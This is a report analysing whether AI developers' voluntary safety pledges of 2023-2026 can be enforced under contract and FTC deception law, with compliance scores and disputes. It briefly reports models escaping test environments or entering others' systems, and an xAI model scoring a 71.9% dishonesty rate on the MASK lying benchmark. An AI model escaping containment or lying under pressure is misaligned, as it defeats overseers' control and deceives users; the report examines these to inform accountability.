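# Can frontier AI developers be held to their voluntary safety commitments in law?

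## What the companies promised, to whom and in what words

Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, have made a series of voluntary safety commitments. These are public promises about safety that no law required them to make. The companies have promised governments that they will test models before release, guard them against theft, tell the public what the models can and cannot do and, in extreme cases, not build a model at all. The main promises are in four texts: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026.

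None of the four names a penalty or an enforcer. Anyone who wants a court or regulator to act on a broken promise therefore has to rely on a law written for another purpose, such as consumer protection, investor protection, contract, or the governance of charities and companies. The exact wording matters a good deal under all of these laws, because a promise to do something checkable by a known date can support a claim where a statement of good intentions cannot.

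### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight pledges. The text, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to:

1. test models through internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find out how it fails;
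2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop and deploy watermarks or similar tools, so that users can recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they should not be used for;
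7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy frontier AI to help with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and cancer.

The eighth pledge commits the companies to little more than staying in business, but the first is more substantial. It commits them to a detailed testing regime that draws on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope", with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. But the pledge also describes safety testing as an open area of science, and the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that it specifies no common tests or benchmarks. A company that hired two outside chemists for an afternoon could therefore argue that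 it had complied, though one that hired no outside experts could not.

WilmerHale similarly complained that the sixth pledge doesn't specify how often companies must report or in how much detail. The complaint about frequency seems harsh, since the pledge calls for a report on every significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal effects and the results of adversarial testing. But companies do decide how much detail to give, and whether it would be "responsible" to disclose a test of dangerous capabilities.

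Where a pledge mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the models that a covered model must surpass. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, took this to mean the next generation of models. That was a natural reading in 2023, but it leaves unclear whether later generations are covered. If "current" means July 2023, every flagship model of recent years is covered. If it means the day of each release, the pledge covers only a model more powerful than everything else on the market, and the company in second place has not promised outside testing. The list of named models fits the fixed date better, though a defendant would surely argue for the other reading.

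Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight pledges but covers models more powerful than the signing company's own current best, so it also applies to companies well behind the leaders. It also has more hedges. Testers need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and testing must be consistent with privacy law and the company's existing contracts. Apple signed alone in a third round in July 2024, Slashdot reported, bringing the total to 16.

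Both versions state, in the same words, that the companies "intend" the pledges to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They give no end date and no procedure for withdrawal. They also do not specify what happens if new rules cover only three of the eight pledges, or whose regulations would count, so a company might point to a federal rule, a state statute or a foreign one. Because the pledges express only an intention to continue, a company that changes its mind can say that it did intend to at the time.

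It is also hard to say to whom the companies made these promises. The text says they are "making" commitments but names no recipient, though the administration wrote of a duty to the public in the July preamble. The administration evidently did not think the promises were enforceable. In the same preamble, it described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the White House's fact sheet for the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presents them as a bridge to government action.

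Some companies then repeated the promises in their own name. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the list, including the duration clause, on the company's website. Where a promise appears can decide a case under consumer law, because a customer deciding whether to buy is far more likely to see it on the seller's site than in a White House PDF.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set on 21 May 2024, at a summit they co-hosted. The AGORA archive's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea,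 and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The text sets out three outcomes. Companies are to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models; be accountable for doing so, with assigned roles and adequate resources; and be suitably transparent about it to outsiders, including governments. To demonstrate this, each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which met in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own account of which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does. The promise to publish one by a given date is about the easiest to check of any in the four texts.

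The most striking promise in the Seoul text is to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. Companies must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company writes its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and makes its own assessment of what risk remains. The Seoul text may therefore matter in law mainly because it led companies to publish frameworks, which can contain definite statements about definite tests, of a kind that no summit declaration would include.

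Under the Seoul text, risk assessments should consider the results of independent evaluators "as appropriate", which leaves companies a lot of discretion. But the signatories also affirm their commitment to implement current best practices, and the text's list of these practices is a shortened version of the eight White House pledges, beginning with "internal and external red-teaming". Companies that had not signed the 2023 pledges, such as xAI, Mistral and Samsung, therefore took on their substance at Seoul. The Seoul commitments also cover a wider class of models, since their definition of frontier AI includes models that merely match the most advanced ones.

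The Seoul text has no end date either. It says that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" and that the companies will explain any changes, and their reasons, in public updates. The companies may therefore change how they meet the three outcomes, but the clause doesn't permit them to drop the outcomes. A company that rewrites its framework without a public explanation breaks its promise, even if the new framework is better.

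### The two texts of 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came out of a White House meeting on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The News International, in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), lists SpaceX instead of xAI, and a plaintiff would need to know which company Musk was signing for. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, places the accord in the context of a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had escaped test environments or entered other people's systems.

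The accord is short: one page of text and a page of signatures. It has four layers. Each company is to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
- empower an internal team to check those controls;
- "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the words that the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes;
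- designate an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The outside auditor and the board committee are concrete commitments that go further than the 2023 pledges. But the auditor assesses whether controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Wheeler (2026) makes this objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, arguing that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

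The phrase "morally binding" comes from Trump's remarks to reporters. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Duball adds that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump also likened the document to "a constitution", while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start".

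Two features of the wording would nevertheless interest a lawyer, and both appear in the fuller text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). First, the signatories accept responsibility for developing their technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and offer the four layers as reasons for customers to be confident. The eight pledges of 2023 contain no comparable sentence. Second, the signatories state that they are committed to these steps whether or not the law comes to require them, whereas under the 2023 clause new regulation would end the pledges.

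The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026, but published copies differ on who endorsed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies, and adds that the text remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, lists nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia, which had all signed in Washington six weeks earlier. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy does not. This difference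 is small, but anyone suing over a text has to establish which version the defendant signed.

Developers that signed the declaration commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to implement "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is new and fairly definite. Their promise on outside testing is more qualified. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has no outside evaluator might therefore claim that continuing without one is consistent with its existing practice. Everyone present also jointly promised to ensure "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but this promise has content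 only where such standards exist. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint by the French group CeSIA that the Call lacks teeth.

### Firm, hedged and aspirational words

In this report, a promise is firm if an outsider could tell whether the company had done what it promised. It is hedged if the promised act is clear but a qualifier lets the company decide when the promise applies. It is aspirational if it states a belief or a general aim.

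| Text | Firm | Hedged | Aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | "commit to publish reports" on significant new models; use independent experts for major releases | disclose dangerous-capability tests where "responsible"; engage with governments "as appropriate" | "work toward information sharing"; "commit generally to empowering" safety teams |
| Seoul, 2024 | publish a safety framework by the Paris summit; "commit not to develop or deploy" beyond the threshold | consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | "continually invest" in better risk management |
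| Joint Commitment, 2026 | "partner with" an outside auditor; designate a board committee | keep controls working "as intended" | it "may make sense to codify" the steps |
| Paris Call, 2026 | "implement fail-safe mechanisms" | support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | "acknowledge" the risk of stripped safeguards; "working on" a governance structure |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Seoul pledge not to deploy is firm only once the company has published a threshold that someone else can apply. The verb "commit" is little help in placing a pledge, since the 2023 drafters used it both for publishing reports and for supporting students' education. Courts call statements like those in the right-hand column puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for anyone to rely on, and so not actionable. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, an essay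 on the seven companies' pledges, concedes that many of them are vague or concern the future, but argues that some, such as the commitment to internal and external testing, are actionable now.

### How a promise acquires legal force

There are three ways in which a promise like these can come to matter in law.

A statute may require what a company has promised. The News International observes that the accord's demands for internal controls and outside auditors also appear in state and federal draft rules. California has already enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This turns much of the central Seoul promise into a legal duty. A claim for breach of that duty rests on the statute, so the earlier promise is hardly needed. The promise may even lapse if the statute counts as a regulation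 on "substantially the same issues" under the White House clause.

A contract requires an exchange, and it is difficult to find in the texts of 2023 and 2024 what the companies received in return for their pledges. But a developer can write the same words into an agreement with a hospital, a ministry or a business customer, who may then sue if the developer breaks them. Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and injustice would otherwise follow. A corporate charter that states a safety purpose is roughly similar, because those who run the company have accepted its terms.

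A company may also be liable if its promise misleads someone whom the law protects. The wrong is then the false impression rather than the broken promise itself. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in its note on the seven companies that failing to keep a public pledge could expose them to action under Section 5, as the FTC had already treated other companies' broken public promises as potential violations. The states have very similar laws against unfair or deceptive acts and practices (UDAP laws), and securities law protects investors. These laws can apply even though the White House text lacks a penalty, because the statute supplies one or lets a court order a remedy. But it matters who heard the promise, since an official at a signing ceremony is neither a consumer nor a shareholder. This also creates an awkward incentive,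 because a company that promised nothing has less to fear than one that promised and fell short.

### The example case

A hypothetical developer signs the White House commitments in July 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, and lists both on its website. It then releases a model without the promised outside testing. The model outperforms everything else on the market, so it falls within scope under any reading of the word "current".

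The developer could argue that the Seoul text called for independent evaluation only "as appropriate", although the same document commits it to external red-teaming as a best practice. Its case is much weaker under the White House text, because the release was a major one, the model was in scope, and the pledge called for independent experts. Its remaining argument on the wording is that the pledge had already expired, because some legislature had regulated substantially the same issues by the day of the release.

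## How far the promises were kept, and what can be proved

Whichever law claimants rely on, they have to show that the company broke its promise, and the evidence is often in the company's own files. Outsiders have still tried to work out how well companies complied, most thoroughly for the White House commitments of 2023.

### Scoring the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight pledges down into 30 indicators, each tied to a passage of the text. Each of the 16 signatories scored one on an indicator if it had published enough to show that it had done what the passage describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers counted only material that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Where an indicator concerned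 a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the pledges. Opposing lawyers would presumably disagree more often than these researchers, who were working together with the same rubric.

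The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, and no other company scored above 50%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

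The scores varied even more by pledge:

| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar tools | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The figure for watermarks is inflated because companies whose models don't produce audio or images got full marks by default. The eight companies whose models do produce them averaged 84%.

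The last row has two figures because the study gives 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its body. The difference comes from how Palantir is scored. The detailed scores give it full marks by default because it doesn't build frontier models, while the text lists it among the companies with zero. Without that credit, the average falls from 22.9% to 16.7%. The result is poor either way, since at least ten companies scored zero and the best performers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators.

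### Why a zero is not a breach

A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Apart from the sixth pledge, on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such evidence. A company might guard its model weights very well and have a decent security reason for not disclosing how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this.

A low score does not prove a breach. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but scored zero for both types. The researchers could not tell whether the internal exercises covered the right risks or whether the external ones amounted to an organised programme, but in court Salesforce could produce its records.

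The scores can also be too high. Scale AI earned its point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge, although the pledge calls for outside experts to red-team every major release within scope. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

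The study shows that companies documented their compliance inconsistently, which doesn't establish that they complied inconsistently. For seven of the eight pledges, they had not promised to document compliance at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) therefore overstates the evidence when it cites the study as finding that companies "inconsistently fulfilled" their commitments.

The sixth pledge is different because a company breaks it by not publishing a report it promised to publish. By the end of 2024, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had earned the point for reporting safety evaluations of their flagship models. A claimant would still have to show that the flagship model was powerful enough for the pledge to cover it.

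Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the pledges, and the researchers disagreed with some of them. Meta said that it had met the information-sharing pledge by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond what was already public. Meta has a reasonable argument, since the pledge is to share information "among companies and governments" and both can read a public document. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The pledge expressly requires existing programmes to include AI systems, so Salesforce would have to show that its programme did.

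### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the 16 original signatories and four that joined later. It divides them as follows:

- **Published a framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, plus the later signatories Magic and Nvidia.
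- **Published something else:** IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- **Published nothing of the kind:** Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, plus the later signatories 01.AI and Minimax.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed twelve frameworks at the end of the year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not honoured the pledge.

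The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original 16 just after the deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that the group found six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. In its own announcement, The Midas Project (2025) names Meta and xAI among the ten that did not fulfil every component. Both had published something, so they were presumably among the four that partly met the commitments. The highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic.

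Breach is easiest to prove against companies such as Mistral that published no safety framework. If a company did publish one, a claimant must show that the company failed to follow it. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve published frameworks and found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

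### xAI's late framework

xAI did publish a document on the day of the deadline, but it was a draft. The xAI (2025) text applied only to future models "not currently in development". It left its thresholds as "X%", with examples in brackets, and said that the company planned to release an updated version within three months.

The three months ran out on 10 May 2025. Three days later, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that xAI had missed the date, as the Midas Project had pointed out. In July xAI faced further criticism over the lack of safety reporting on its new model, Grok 4. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Fortune, 2025). xAI published a full framework on 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

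xAI could argue that it broke no promise, because the February draft was a safety framework and arrived on time. This seems weak, since the Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds and the draft set none. xAI has a better defence on the May date, because it had written that it "planned" to release an update, and a company can miss a date it sincerely planned to meet.

The August framework created a more serious problem. In it, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. But the threshold is set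 for "system deployment", with no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control may well be greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

A threshold of one lie in two is lenient, but it provides far better evidence than the February draft could have. That draft had only the placeholder "X%" for its threshold, so no result could be shown to exceed it.

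### The delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Fortune (2025) argued on 9 April that this broke the promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul. Fortune reported that Google had told the magazine a week earlier that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

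The six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. In it, Google said that a detailed technical report would come after the 2.5 series became generally available, and that it would report separately on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. According to TIME, the document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

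The dispute resumed on 29 August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google said it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and with outside experts including the firms Apollo Research and Dreadnode.

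Some of this is easy to prove. Google advertised the model as its most capable and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so Google would struggle to argue that the White House pledge did not cover the model. The dates of release and publication are also public. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, notes that Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage. But the White House pledge concerns public releases, and a release labelled experimental is still public.

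Google's best defence is that the pledge sets no deadline, so the promised report, which critics say came about a month late, was not late. A court could decide that a report on a release should accompany the release, but it would have to infer that requirement because the pledge does not state it.

The accusation about outside testing is more serious and harder to prove. A claimant would need to know when each tester received the model, what Google let them do with it, and whether they finished before the launch. This information is in Google's and the testers' records.

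### Which breaches an outsider could prove

The pledges fall into three groups, according to the evidence a claimant would need. Some concern things that happen in public. Others concern things inside the company, and proving a breach usually takes an investigator with the legal power to compel people to hand over documents or testify. The third group is so vague that no evidence would settle whether the pledges were kept.

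| Who could prove a breach? | Examples |
|---|---|
| An outsider | Publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit; reporting on major new models; explaining changes to a framework; including AI systems in bug bounties; meeting a published score on a public benchmark |
| An investigator with subpoena power | Using outside experts before release; restricting access to model weights; detecting insider threats; sharing risk information with governments; stopping work on a model that crosses an internal threshold |
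| Probably nobody | "Empowering" safety teams; "advancing" privacy; "continually" investing in risk management; supporting efforts to solve society's greatest challenges |

Public evidence doesn't always settle whether a developer kept a promise. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before release.

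A company can also defend itself by citing evaluations that the public cannot see. When the Midas Project asked Google about an upgrade to its Deep Think mode the same month, a spokesperson first relied on evaluations of an older model and then, Gallagher reports, said that Google had carried out additional evaluations. Outsiders cannot check the second answer unless Google publishes those evaluations.

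Independent reviews could help prove whether companies kept their promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies hire outsiders to assess whether they follow their own frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and G42 have committed to doing so. The outside auditors promised in the Joint Commitment of September 2026 might also help. Even if an auditor reports only to the company's board, an investigator then has a specific document to request.

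The developer in the example case released a model without outside testing, which puts its breach in the middle group. To the public, it looks much like a company that tested its model properly but published nothing about it. Half of the 16 White House signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, scored zero for external red-teaming, and the scores don't show which of them skipped it.

A claimant would therefore need some other sign, such as a safety report that describes only internal tests, a statement from the evaluators who usually test the developer's models, or an employee willing to talk. In an American lawsuit, the claimant would need it early, because plaintiffs generally cannot demand a company's internal documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and to survive, the complaint must allege enough facts to make a breach plausible. A regulator with subpoena power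 can demand the testing contracts before it accuses anyone.

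## The federal test for deception, applied to a safety pledge

To win a deception case under the FTC Act, the FTC must show that a company's words or conduct were likely to mislead consumers, even if it can prove that the company broke its pledge. Only the FTC can bring such a case, because the Act gives private parties no right to sue.

Opinions on whether the FTC could enforce the commitments diverged as soon as the White House announced the first ones. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* treated them as obviously unenforceable. The law firm Kelley Drye argued the opposite in *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*. Senior officials of seven companies had publicly affirmed eight principles at the White House, and some of the companies had then repeated them on their own websites. The firm pointed out that the FTC can act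 against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, and that it had done so when the promise was to follow a voluntary code. VentureBeat was right that the pledges created no new rule, but Kelley Drye's argument relies on the existing law against deception.

### What the FTC has to show

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a letter to a congressional committee, now known as the Policy Statement on Deception. It has three elements:

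1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer in question is one acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product.

The statement is agency policy rather than a statute, and two commissioners dissented from it. But courts have accepted it, including a federal appeals court that cited it with approval in a 1992 case against the food company Kraft (Fair, 2019).

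The FTC does not need to show that anyone was actually deceived, only that deception was likely. It does not need to prove actual injury either. If a claim is material, the FTC reasons, some consumers would probably have chosen differently without it, and that is the injury. Nor does the FTC need to prove a bad motive. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, criticises much of the FTC's recent thinking on AI but calls this principle well settled. The developer in the example case could not defend itself by saying that it skipped outside testing because its usual testers were busy that month.

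### A pledge made to a president

The developer's most obvious defence is that it made its promises to governments, which were not shopping for a chatbot.

This defence has some legal basis, because the FTC polices only commercial speech. Its policy statement on advertising (FTC, 2016) is limited to such speech and refers to the factors the agency used in a 1988 case against R.J. Reynolds, a tobacco company that had run a newspaper piece disputing research on smoking and heart disease. The factors include whether the speech promotes demand for a product, whether it describes the product's attributes, how the speaker published it and whether the speaker had an economic motive. Most of these weigh against treating a summit declaration as commercial speech. The companies presumably wanted to influence what governments would do next, which is an economic motive of a kind, but one that lobbyists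 also have.

Kelley Drye says a company can make an enforceable promise anywhere, including in privacy policies, terms of service, blog posts and public forums. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes a similar warning from the FTC, that AI companies must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". But the warning covers commitments to customers, and whether the safety pledges included any is in dispute. The White House connected the 2023 pledges with users when it wrote that trust means making it easy for them to tell whether content is AI-generated. That statement is in the administration's preamble, though, and a company could say that it never adopted the statement.

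The FTC's case is therefore much stronger if the company repeated its promise outside the ceremony. Some companies did so at once. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection, called the red-teaming pledge "a pretty significant commitment", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote a blog post adding commitments of the company's own, as Claims Journal (2023) reported. Remarks to the press are only slightly better evidence than the ceremony, since few people choose software based on what executives tell reporters. Smith's post is closer to a statement to customers, but it also argued for licensing the most capable models, so Microsoft could call it lobbying.

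A list of commitments on the seller's website is better evidence, especially if the product pages link to it. The developer in the example case has such a list. A visitor comparing providers would naturally read it as information about how this developer makes its products, so the FTC could probably establish a representation to consumers. The FTC would rely less on a website for the Joint Commitment of September 2026, because its signatories wrote in the text about building trust with customers.

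### When a broken promise becomes a false statement

Davis Wright Tremaine described the 2023 pledges as generally "forward-looking", which makes the deception test harder to apply to them. A promise that outside experts will test a company's next model is neither true nor false on the day the company makes it, unlike a statement that they have already tested one.

The common law of fraud treats a promise as a statement that the speaker intends to keep it, so the promise is a misrepresentation only if the speaker doesn't. On this narrow view, a developer that sincerely intended in July 2023 to hire outside testers, and later changed its mind, misrepresented nothing. It might produce the budget it had set aside for testing as evidence of its intent. The rule that motive is irrelevant doesn't defeat this defence. The FTC can ignore why a company misled people, but it still has to show that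 the statement was misleading, and on the narrow view that depends on whether the company intended to keep its promise.

The FTC has taken a broader view. Its 1983 statement lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices the agency has found deceptive, and cites examples. Jay Norris, a mail-order seller, did not consistently meet its claims of "immediate and prompt" delivery. Southern States Distributing did not honour its maintenance guarantees, and Skylark Originals did not promptly honour its money-back guarantee. In summarising these cases, the FTC mentions the sellers' failure to perform but not their state of mind when they made the promise. But each seller owed the buyer something under a guarantee or contract. A chatbot subscriber does not receive the safety test as part of the service, so a court could easily distinguish these cases.

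The FTC's best argument is that, the day after the release, the example developer's website still lists a pledge to have outside experts test every major new model. Someone who visits that day will probably read the pledge as a description of how the developer works now, rather than a record of what it intended in 2023, and that description is false. Whether the original promise was sincere doesn't matter here, because the misleading statement is the one the developer is still making after skipping the test. The duration clause in the White House text strengthens the argument by giving readers good reason to think the pledges still apply.

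The FTC could also present the same facts as an omission. A company can deceive people by leaving out information needed to correct a false impression that its own words created. The developer could have corrected the impression with a sentence on its website saying that this model had not gone through outside testing.

This argument is stronger for a standing page headed "Our commitments", which is addressed to today's visitors, than for a press release dated 21 July 2023, which is arguably only a record of a past announcement. The difference also affects how much support Kelley Drye can draw from its main precedents, in which companies falsely claimed to comply with programmes for transferring data from Europe. Those claims were about the present, so a safety pledge resembles them only if reasonable readers take it to be current.

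### Hedges, puffery and the reasonable reader

Kelley Drye emphasises that the FTC reads a statement as an ordinary consumer would, not as a contracts lawyer. The FTC judges the net impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An interpretation can be reasonable if a significant minority of consumers share it, even if most don't. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But the FTC does not protect people from every misunderstanding, and gives the example of the few who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

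This rule matters for the White House pledges because it is unclear whether they cover only models that lead the market on the day of release. In a contract case, a court would have to decide which reading is correct. Under Section 5, however, the FTC can win if a significant minority of reasonable visitors thought the pledge covered the new model. A company in second place could therefore be liable for skipping outside tests even if it had understood the pledge correctly.

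The rule can also help companies. If a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. A hospital's procurement department is more likely than a teenager to notice the words "as appropriate" and understand that they leave the company discretion.

The effect of a hedge also depends on where the company puts it. Litton advertised the results of a survey and disclosed only in small print that all the service agencies surveyed were Litton-authorised. The FTC held that the small print did not correct the headline's misleading impression. A developer takes the same risk if it announces "We commit to external testing" and leaves the qualifications to a linked PDF. If it writes instead that it considers outside evaluations where appropriate, it tells readers that there may not be any, and the statement would be false only if the developer never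 considered them.

Another defence is puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, which the FTC generally leaves alone. A rough test is whether any fact could show the claim to be false. For example, no fact could show that a company had failed to help address "society's greatest challenges". But vague words can still contribute to deception, depending on the context. The FTC rejected the puffery defence for a seller that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent credence to a wider set of exaggerated claims about the antenna's superiority. A slogan such as "safety comes first" would presumably not support a case on its own, but it could reinforce the impression left by a testing pledge just below it.

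The FTC may now be willing to find specific claims in vague language. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. The theory relies partly on companies' implicit claims about their products. Sayyed objects that much of the marketing the FTC quotes, such as "Meet your thinking partner", is puffery. He argues that if the FTC thinks consumers find a specific promise in such phrases, it needs surveys or similar evidence for each company.

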